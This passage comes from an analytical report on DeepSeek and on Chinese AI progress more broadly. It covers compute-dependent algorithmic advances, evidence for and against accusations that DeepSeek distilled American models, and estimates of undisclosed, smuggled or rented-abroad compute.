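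A shortage of chips could also make it harder to discover new algorithms. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* separates compute-dependent advances, which help little until a developer uses a lot of compute, from compute-independent ones, which already help at small scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classes the transformer and the mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order) and FlashAttention (a faster way of calculating attention) as compute-independent. If this division is right, a country short of chips could keep finding compute-independent advances but would struggle to find compute-dependent ones.

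The experiments behind the division tested only one advance classed as compute-dependent, a method for making models cheaper to run, according to a comment on the LessWrong version of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. The experimenters measured its effect on the quality of predictions, which it was not meant to improve. The results support the claim that some advances work at small scale, but provide little evidence on whether others need a large scale.

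*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each one. Among the advances that needed significant resources, the compute required doubled every year. Even so, Barnett concluded that a cap on compute alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

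DeepSeek's practice fits that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues describe testing the techniques extensively on small models, tuning them briefly on large ones, and then combining them all in a single full run. However, one of the models they used to test 8-bit training had 230 billion parameters, so this approach still took far more compute than most laboratories have.

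## Correcting for distillation

Distillation is training a model on the answers of a better one to make it more capable. It undermines compute-based estimates more directly than better algorithms do, because a follower's capability then depends on the leader's models as well as its own chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government all accuse DeepSeek of distilling American models. DeepSeek has denied part of the accusation, and the public evidence is not enough to determine how much V3 and R1 gained from it.

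### From prompts to further training

The developer first sends many prompts to a capable model, called the teacher, and saves the answers. It discards the bad ones, for example by checking whether a mathematical result is right. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the remaining answers one token at a time. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made up of the tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces this quantity:

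L = −Σ ln P(y_t | x, y₁, …, y_(t−1)), summed over all T tokens

P is the probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. A token with a probability of 10% adds 2.3 to the total, while one with a probability of 90% adds only 0.1. Pre-training works the same way, but mostly uses text that people wrote.

Google researchers developed the original distillation technique in 2015 for image and speech recognition, according to the AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Developers now often use it to create training data for language models. It is a standard method. Google, for example, distils its large Gemini models into the cheaper Gemini Flash.

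Distillation can teach a student model things that reinforcement learning cannot. R1-Zero learned almost nothing from a question if all 16 of its answers were wrong, but a student can learn from every token of a teacher's worked solution, even on problems it has never solved.

A developer can also use the teacher in less obvious ways. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes Chinese companies using American models to filter errors out of training data and to grade a student's answers during reinforcement learning. A grade of only a few tokens can determine what the student learns from an answer thousands of tokens long.

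The usual compute formula misses most of what distillation contributes. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens of examples. Training a model of V3's size on them once takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 6.4 billion), or 0.04% of V3's training compute. If a more capable model wrote such examples, the student benefits from all the compute used to train that model, but the formula counts only the compute for fine-tuning.

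### The smaller models DeepSeek made from R1

DeepSeek documented one case of distillation itself. It used R1 as the teacher for six smaller models, which it built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. The training set was the collection of about 800,000 examples that DeepSeek had prepared for R1, of which roughly 600,000 involved reasoning. The students had no reinforcement learning of their own. DeepSeek's first R1 paper, from January 2025, gives their scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition:

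| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|
| Student based on Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |
| Student based on Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student based on Llama | 8 billion | 50.4% |
| Student based on Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Student based on Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Student based on Llama | 70 billion | 70.0% |
| R1 (the teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% |

In DeepSeek's tests, even the smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%, at competition mathematics. That did not make the student more capable than GPT-4o overall. Distillation had transferred one skill very well, and an analyst who looked only at that skill would have badly misjudged the model.

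DeepSeek also compared distillation with reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the student that DeepSeek trained from the same base model by distillation scored 72.6%. The comparison leaves out the cost of creating the teacher, so it shows only that distillation works better for a developer who already has access to a strong model. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

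### The accusations against DeepSeek

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out in January 2025. OpenAI and its partner Microsoft investigated whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). Quanta Magazine later summarised press reports from the time, which cited sources who alleged that DeepSeek had distilled o1. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

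If DeepSeek did use o1, it could not simply have copied the model's reasoning, because OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought and showed users only a summary. DeepSeek also had only two months between the release of o1-preview and its own preview of R1. That was enough time to collect a set of answers and train on them, but the answers would have been less useful without the full reasoning.

DeepSeek answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model had learned from web pages, which would have included some AI-generated text. The denial covers only reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek could have used other companies' models, or used OpenAI's for other purposes,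 without contradicting it.

Two outside researchers found the denial credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as one could expect in a publication. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who had refereed the paper, could not rule out that DeepSeek had used examples from OpenAI's models, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 showed that its method could work without such examples. That evidence is limited because many of the attempts started from Qwen models, which may already have been trained on output from American models.

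On 12 February 2026 OpenAI repeated its accusation in a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China. OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through intermediaries that concealed their origin. In a passage quoted by Just Security, it also said that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation automatically. According to Bloomberg, the memo was about the training of R1's successor, so it is weak evidence about R1 itself.

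Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which it attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek and said it had traced the accounts to specific researchers. It said they had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against a set of criteria, and produce inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions. Anthropic did not date these exchanges, so outsiders cannot tell whether any took place before DeepSeek released R1.

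The US government made the most sweeping accusation in September 2026. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) states that DeepSeek had been distilling American models since at least late 2024 to train V3 and R1. It calls the $5.6 million figure misleading because that figure leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

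The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but most came out too late to have contributed to the original V3 or R1. Claude 3.7, for example, came out in February 2025 and Grok 4 in July. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in August and September, after the period the agencies gave. Of the major models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time. The others could have contributed to DeepSeek's 2025 updates to V3 and R1, and the agencies may have meant those versions too.

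OpenAI and Anthropic compete with DeepSeek and gain if customers and politicians regard its models as copies. Anthropic also supports chip controls and argued in its disclosure that distillation strengthens the case for them. The agencies do not sell models, but they published their conclusions without the underlying records. The accusations could still be true. They are specific, and three separate sources made them, although the agencies may have relied partly on the companies' information.

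### The figures for other Chinese companies

Anthropic accused three other Chinese developers of using Claude on a much larger scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* compiles the figures, all of which are Anthropic's allegations. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by Eric Schmidt, published it as a companion to its October 2026 report.

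| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Disclosed in | What the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | February 2026 | Reasoning, grading, answers on censored topics |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | February 2026 | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | February 2026 | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | June 2026 | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

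DeepSeek's share is about 0.3% of the total. Alibaba's exchanges allegedly averaged 640,000 a day between 22 April and 5 June 2026. At that rate, Alibaba would have matched DeepSeek's total in less than six hours. The figures cover different periods and include only the activity that Anthropic detected, so a company that hid its traffic well would have a low count.

The numbers also do not track model quality. In December 2026 the best open-weight model came from Moonshot AI, which had a far lower count than Alibaba or MiniMax. The agencies allege that Moonshot later used much data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that data would not appear in the February figure.

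Anthropic's account of MiniMax is the most informative because Anthropic detected the activity before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new version of Claude within 24 hours of its release. If that is right, MiniMax thought a small improvement in the teacher model was worth an immediate change of plan.

None of the six companies that the agencies named in September (these four, StepFun and Z.ai) replied to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The embassy had called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai interpreted the April accusation as a sign of American unease about China's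 open models.

Chinese officials took a milder line in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, they told US Commerce Department officials that distillation was a standard technique and that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing concrete. Reuters obtained this account from an American official, and AsiaOne published it in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

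For the same article, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which are better evidence of distillation than competitors' allegations. In April 2025, for instance, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese for small Qwen models. They disclosed this even though OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models. The documents establish that Chinese developers distil American models, but not that DeepSeek did so for V3 or R1.

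### How much the data could explain

Anthropic counted exchanges, so an analyst has to convert them into tokens to compare them with V3's training data. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, or about 9,400 to 25,000 per exchange. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were of average length, they contained 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens.

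The data DeepSeek allegedly obtained through distillation would amount to between 0.01% and 0.03% of V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens. To reach even 1%, DeepSeek would have needed about 40 to 100 times as much as Anthropic reported. So little data could not have replaced the pre-training that gave V3 its general knowledge and command of language.

But the data DeepSeek allegedly extracted would be large for the stages after pre-training, equal to between a fifth and three fifths of the 6.4 billion tokens in R1's fine-tuning set. CNAS argues that the tokens extracted by all three companies, even divided among them, exceed R1's set by orders of magnitude. An equal division would give each company about 8 to 21 times R1's set. But DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges, so the argument does not hold for it.

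A small set of examples can matter after pre-training because the model already has most of the knowledge it needs. The examples mainly teach it how to use that knowledge, for instance by working through a problem in steps and checking the result. Guo and colleagues report that, during R1's development, fine-tuning the V3 base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning raised its AIME 2024 score from 15.6% to 59.0%.

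An experiment by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, separated the effect of choosing examples well from the effect of having many. They collected 59,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. They then repeated the training with smaller sets:

| Training examples | AIME 2024 score |
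|---|---|
| None | 26.7% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% |

Training on the 1,000 well-chosen examples worked almost as well as training on the full set, although AIME 2024 has only 30 questions and the last two rows differ by one correct answer. It took seven H100 GPU-hours, compared with 394 for the full set. On this evidence, 150,000 exchanges would be more than enough to improve a model's reasoning.

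*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found clear limits to distillation in models with up to 13 billion parameters trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human judges rated about 70% of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better, but the models had mostly learned ChatGPT's confident style and improved little on tasks that the training examples did not cover. A stronger base model helped more than additional imitation data. The models were much weaker than V3 and the experiment predates reasoning models, so the findings do not contradict the later results on mathematics. The findings suggest that distillation works best when the student model is already strong and the examples closely match the skill the developer wants.

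The best evidence that distillation did not contribute much to R1's mathematical reasoning is R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 without training on any examples of reasoning. That is 19 points more than the base model scored after fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Even if all of those examples had come from o1, DeepSeek had a method that worked better without them. This argument relies on DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, but the company published the method and the model, and others have obtained similar effects on a smaller scale.

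The case is weaker for V3. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on about 1.5 million unpublished examples, a figure that *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* repeats. Some of them could have come from GPT-4o, which was available throughout V3's development. Distilled examples might have improved V3's answers to ordinary questions, where no simple rule can check the result and a good teacher model is most useful. They would not explain how DeepSeek pre-trained such a strong base model with so little compute, unless it also used American models on a large scale to write or filter the pre-training data, and nobody has published evidence that it did.

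The agencies' objection to the $5.6 million figure is only partly reasonable. At $15 per million output tokens, the price of Anthropic's Sonnet models, 3.8 billion tokens would cost $57,000, so adding DeepSeek's bill for the data Anthropic detected would raise V3's reported cost by only about 1%. The research and training that made the teacher capable cost vastly more, and DeepSeek would have benefited from that work without paying for it. But researchers also benefit from published papers without paying for the work behind them, and accountants do not include that work in the cost of a training run.

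The low price also weakens the CNAS report's argument that distillation must be worthwhile because competitive companies would otherwise be making "a remarkable strategic error". A company would spend $57,000 on data even for a modest improvement. The argument is stronger for Alibaba and MiniMax, whose alleged use of Claude would have cost far more.

### Estimates of the effect on the American lead

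American officials and researchers disagree about how important distillation is. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, and the agencies called it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner testified that it was unlikely to be the only factor or even the main one. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) attributed R1's advance mainly to reinforcement learning and predicted that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without ending it.

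Only one of these participants has publicly estimated the effect of distillation. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports his remarks but no calculation behind them.

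The lag formula from the discussion of algorithmic efficiency offers a rough check. If the compute gap kept widening at the rates Epoch AI measured in January 2025, the leaders had about 18 times as much training compute by July 2026. With algorithms improving between 2.8-fold and sixfold a year and no distillation, the expected lag would be 10 to 13 months. Chhabra's lower figure falls within that range, but the upper one would fit only if algorithms improved about 1.4-fold a year, which is slower than any of the published estimates.

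The actual lag is six to nine months, so this leaves one to seven months to explain. Distillation may account for some of it, but so may undisclosed compute, unusually good engineering, or benchmarks that overstate Chinese models' capability. The calculation also extends an old trend by a year and a half. It suggests that distillation could shorten the lag considerably without being the main reason Chinese models are close to the frontier.

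### Telling distilled progress from independent progress

Converging scores cannot show how much Chinese models gained from distillation, because a model that learned from Claude and one that improved independently could have the same score, as SCSP acknowledges. By SCSP's reading of Epoch AI's index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then grew to nine by November 2025. The gap widened in a year when, according to the agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling on an industrial scale. But American models also improved rapidly that year, and the gap might have grown more without distillation.

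The pattern of strengths and weaknesses is no more conclusive. Chinese models have done better on science and programming benchmarks than on abstract puzzles. CNAS points out that one would expect this if developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract, but one would also expect it if they had spent limited resources on the skills that customers pay for.

Traces of American models in a Chinese one would be somewhat better evidence. In July 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a recognisable pattern in a model's output that can carry over to a student model trained on that output. It could show that a developer had trained on the teacher's text, but not how much the student gained from it. A student could also pick up some traces from AI-generated text on the web, as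 DeepSeek acknowledged for R1's base model.

Training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data, would show decisively how much distillation contributed. To run this test, outsiders would need the developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, and CNAS estimates that a full-scale version would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments are affordable, but their results might not hold for larger models or for newer uses of a teacher model, such as grading.

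Partial evidence is more realistic. Comparing dated access records with model release dates could at least rule some accusations in or out. An independent laboratory could repeat a published method with a base model whose training data predates modern chatbots. Analysts could also look for abilities that a Chinese model had before any available American model did, since it could not have distilled those. If American companies cut off a developer's access and its progress suddenly slowed, that would suggest it had depended on that access, provided its chip supply had not changed at the same time.

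### Limiting distillation

American companies look for unusual patterns of use, check the identity of customers more strictly, hide their models' full reasoning, and share information about suspicious accounts. Chhabra said Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week for facilitating distillation. A developer can also reach models through resellers and cloud platforms, and CNAS notes that the platforms' privacy commitments may prevent a model's owner from seeing how customers use the model.

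Stricter measures also affect legitimate users. The agencies recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that wrongly suspected customers would get worse answers without knowing it. Toner warned that efforts to block distillation could make American products harder to use and divert attention from other threats, such as theft of the models themselves.

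These defences add a variable to forecasts that is unrelated to chips. A follower that relies on distillation can only learn from models it can access, so its lag may grow if the leaders restrict access or keep their best models private. The effect would probably not be immediate, because student models keep the abilities they have already acquired, and other developers can use a student as a teacher once its weights are published.

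## Correcting for undisclosed compute

Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that somebody else paid for, but in January 2025 many sceptics had a simpler explanation for V3. They thought DeepSeek had far more compute than it admitted, though they often meant different things by this. Some meant the experiments behind V3, which DeepSeek had openly left out of its $5.576 million figure. Others meant chips that its parent company had bought legally but that the V3 report did not describe, H100s smuggled into China, or chips rented abroad. The evidence for each is different, and each would change a compute-based estimate by a different amount.

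### The experiments before the final run

A laboratory's development compute includes small trials, failed runs, synthetic data and models it never releases. DeepSeek has not disclosed its total, but figures from other companies give some idea of how much of the total usually goes to final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax for Epoch AI. They took OpenAI's spending from an earlier Epoch estimate, and that of Z.ai and MiniMax from the documents for their Hong Kong stock market listings in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of the final runs from each model's training compute, the speed of the chips and an assumed rental price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour.

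The last column of the table divides V3's $5.576 million by each company's share.

| Company | Development compute spending | Share spent on final runs | V3's implied total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion (2024) | 9.6% | $58 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | 12.3% | $45 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million (late 2024 to late 2025) | 22.6% | $25 million |

The range of $25 million to $58 million is only illustrative. Each share is based on about a year of spending and all the models a company released, whereas the V3 figure covers a single model. DeepSeek released several other models in 2024, and some of the experiments for V3 must also have contributed to V2 or R1.

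The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the company's video models, its share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That interval alone would put V3's total between $24 million and $87 million. Z.ai's spending figure covers only compute from outside suppliers, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

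DeepSeek may not resemble any of these companies. Denain and Wu point out that a company behind the frontier can learn from the leaders which ideas work and skip many experiments, so it should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not. DeepSeek was also behind the frontier, but it invented some of its own methods, and SemiAnalysis reports that compressed attention alone took a team several months. The shares also measure spending, and because chips sit idle more often during experiments than in a final run, experiments account for a smaller share of operations than of spending.

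Analysts should easily notice that this compute is missing, but estimating the amount is harder. High-Flyer itself funded DeepSeek, so analysts in early 2025 had no prospectus like those Z.ai and MiniMax later published.

### Chips that DeepSeek owned but did not describe

DeepSeek could also draw on High-Flyer's A100s. SemiAnalysis says High-Flyer bought 10,000 of them in 2021. According to Financial Times reporting cited by CSIS, High-Flyer had spent 1.2 billion yuan (about $180 million) on two data centres by mid-2022, and only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many of these chips. The V3 report described only the H800s used in the final run. In the September 2025 supplement that gave R1's costs, DeepSeek acknowledged owning A100s.

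SemiAnalysis published the best-known estimate of the whole stock on 31 January 2025. It estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the H20. CSIS gives the full mix, including the older A100s. These chips differ greatly in speed, so the table also converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same number of operations per second.

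| Chip | Estimated number | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents | Ever legal for Chinese companies to buy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 10,000 | 32% | 3,200 | Yes |
| H800 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | Yes |
| H100 | 10,000 | 100% | 10,000 | No |
| H20 | 30,000 | 15% | 4,500 | Yes |
| Total | 60,000 | | 27,700 | |

On these figures, chips that DeepSeek could have bought legally made up nearly two thirds of its computing power. V3's final training run used about a fifth of the H800s.

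SemiAnalysis put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Of the money DeepSeek had already spent, it said only that it was confident the investment in GPUs exceeded $500 million. SemiAnalysis presumably calculated these figures from the number of chips, so they do not confirm that number. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used them for trading. The chips were spread over several sites, and some of the H20s may still have been on order.

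SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, so outsiders cannot check the mix directly, and the indirect evidence conflicts. DeepSeek advertised jobs with unrestricted access to tens of thousands of GPUs, which suggests a large stock, although recruiters have reason to exaggerate. But when R1 became popular, DeepSeek's service suffered outages and the company stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, while CSIS thought a shortage of computing capacity was far more likely.

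Developers need not describe their hardware, so an analyst looking for undisclosed chips has to start with purchases, data centres and interviews from before a model's release. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the documentation of the platform's 4,000 most downloaded models in May 2026. Several companies, including DeepSeek, had reportedly trained models on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Z.ai was the only notable laboratory that had documented doing so.

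### The claim of 50,000 H100s

A much stronger claim, that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, spread at the same time. The German technology site Heise attributes it to a CNBC interview with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, an American company that prepares training data for AI developers. Heise suggests Wang may have misunderstood the figure of 50,000 Hopper chips.

That explanation fits the numbers. SemiAnalysis warned that its estimate of 50,000 Hopper chips did not mean 50,000 H100s, and it put the number of H100s at only about 10,000. The whole mix could do about as much arithmetic as 24,500 H100s, so Wang's version roughly doubled DeepSeek's computing power. It also implied that the entire stock was illegal, although most of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate were legal. No public evidence supports 50,000 H100s, and the support for even 10,000 consists of anonymous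 sources and a US official's statement that gave no number.

### Smuggled chips

DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any H100s it owned, because disclosing them would have meant admitting to a breach of US law. CSIS nevertheless sees V3's techniques for coping with slow links between chips as strong evidence that DeepSeek used H800s, a point it credits to the analyst Ben Thompson. The techniques show that DeepSeek designed V3 for H800s, but it could still have had H100s for other work. Some Chinese media reported that it had trained R1 on H100s.

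Documents from Nvidia support DeepSeek's account of R1. In January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Moolenaar was criticizing Nvidia, but the records he cited describe R1's development on chips that Nvidia had been allowed to sell.

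US officials have made broader accusations without publishing their evidence. In June 2025 a senior official said that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls. The official would not say whether DeepSeek had succeeded, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s, according to *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies* (Tom's Hardware).

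In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper. According to its unnamed sources, as summarised in Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), data centres in other countries installed the chips and passed an inspection, then the equipment was dismantled and shipped to China. Nvidia said that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued every tip, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. DeepSeek did not respond to The Information.

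In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official made the same accusation. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes the official as saying the Blackwells were probably in DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia and the company was expected to remove technical traces of them from the model. The official did not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond.

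Some technical evidence followed in November, when Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* described a way to identify hardware from a model's published parameters. Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking numbers calculated from a starting value called a seed. The chip's cores produce these numbers in parallel, so the numbers' arrangement depends on how many cores it has. Training alters the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and arrangements for ones that matched these traces.

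DePue found that both versions of V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. For each of the six Chinese models he linked to Blackwell, the strongest match was between 49 and 1,385 standard deviations, while chance alone should have produced a best match of about 8. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies the type of chip that created a model's starting numbers, which was probably also the type used for training, but it cannot show where the chip was or whether anyone broke the law.

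This does not mean that Blackwells explain the original surprise. V3 matched the Hopper generation, as DeepSeek had reported, but the method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100.

### Court cases and estimates of the black market

Prosecutors have brought several smuggling cases, but none has established in court that DeepSeek received the chips. In the largest, the US Justice Department charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes that the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of them to China, all in April and May 2025, after V3 and R1 had come out.

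In early 2025, Singapore arrested three people over alleged chip smuggling. Kumar and Sahu report in *Where Are They Now* that Taiwanese prosecutors searched 12 locations in May 2026 and detained three people suspected of using forged documents to export Supermicro servers.

The timing of the wider smuggling trade also matters for V3. CSIS found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy H800s. Its industry sources said large smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. That year, The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each of which offered evidence of having completed deals worth more than $100 million.

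Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 159,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 64,000 to 419,000. The 10,000 H100s in the SemiAnalysis estimate would be about 6% of that. The black market was therefore large enough to supply them, which makes the allegation plausible but does not confirm it.

Epoch AI estimated smuggled compute in two ways. One started with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported missing or diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each sold. For 2024 and 2025 together, the two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch's combined estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total compute. The 90% interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows what share of the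 smuggling goes undetected.

A later Epoch estimate may be far higher. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports it as about two million advanced chips over the same two years. Epoch's April estimate, counted in chips rather than H100-equivalents, was 466,000.

Analysts can look for smuggled chips by comparing what a company imported with what it installed. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A gap like that justifies an investigation but does not show that the missing chips reached China. Inspections can also miss smuggled servers, because smugglers have copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other servers and shown those to inspectors.

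CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though the researchers considered the data unreliable.

Trade records seem to show only a small part of the traffic. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments between 2023 and 2025. Their total value was about $13.4 million, or about 0.5% of the value in the Supermicro case.

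All these methods are better at estimating a national total than at identifying who ends up using the chips, so a forecast for China as a whole can use them directly. For a single laboratory, an analyst needs evidence that connects the chips to the company, such as its internal records or the traces that DePue found in V4.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese developer can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China, by renting a data centre elsewhere, sending over its training data and bringing back the finished model. According to Epoch AI, the controls in force in April 2026 generally permitted this, as long as the customer was not under sanctions and did not use the chips for a prohibited purpose. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) quotes an investor as saying that the controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses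 it". *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports new US rules meant to curb this access.

Some of the best-documented cases come from Malaysia. In March 2025, engineers from a Chinese AI company flew there with suitcases containing 80 terabytes of data to train models on rented Nvidia servers, according to Fudzilla's *China dodges US chip bans with Malaysian data laundering* (2025). At about four bytes per token, V3's training text would take up roughly 60 terabytes, so a few suitcases can hold enough data for a very large training run. In June 2025, a Malaysian ministry was investigating an alleged breach involving Nvidia's chips, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025).

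Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that a data centre operator was installing about 36,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said in 2026 that Moonshot AI had gained access to advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. The companies involved can be hard to trace. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation that found Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

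The evidence that DeepSeek rented chips abroad for V3 or R1 is weak. The US official quoted in June 2025 said that DeepSeek "is seeking" remote access to data centres in Southeast Asia, but both models were already out by then. SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres. MiniMax, by contrast, uses only cloud services for its development compute, though its figures do not show how much of that compute is outside China.

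Analysts can easily miss chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because an inventory of chips in China excludes them and an inventory of chips in Malaysia attributes them to Malaysia. Analysts can look instead for long leases, data centres built for a single foreign customer, and cloud spending in company accounts. A model's parameters may also carry traces of a chip that its Chinese developer cannot legally import, which would mean that the developer either smuggled the chips or used them abroad. For V4, the US government alleges smuggling, but DePue's evidence fits both explanations.

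### How much hidden chips could explain

DeepSeek could plausibly have done V3's reported final run on 2,048 legally bought H800s, without any hidden chips. A much larger run would also have been hard to hide, because V3's size is public and any extra compute must have gone into extra tokens. To reach GPT-4's estimated training compute, V3 would have needed about 92 trillion tokens, almost six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1.

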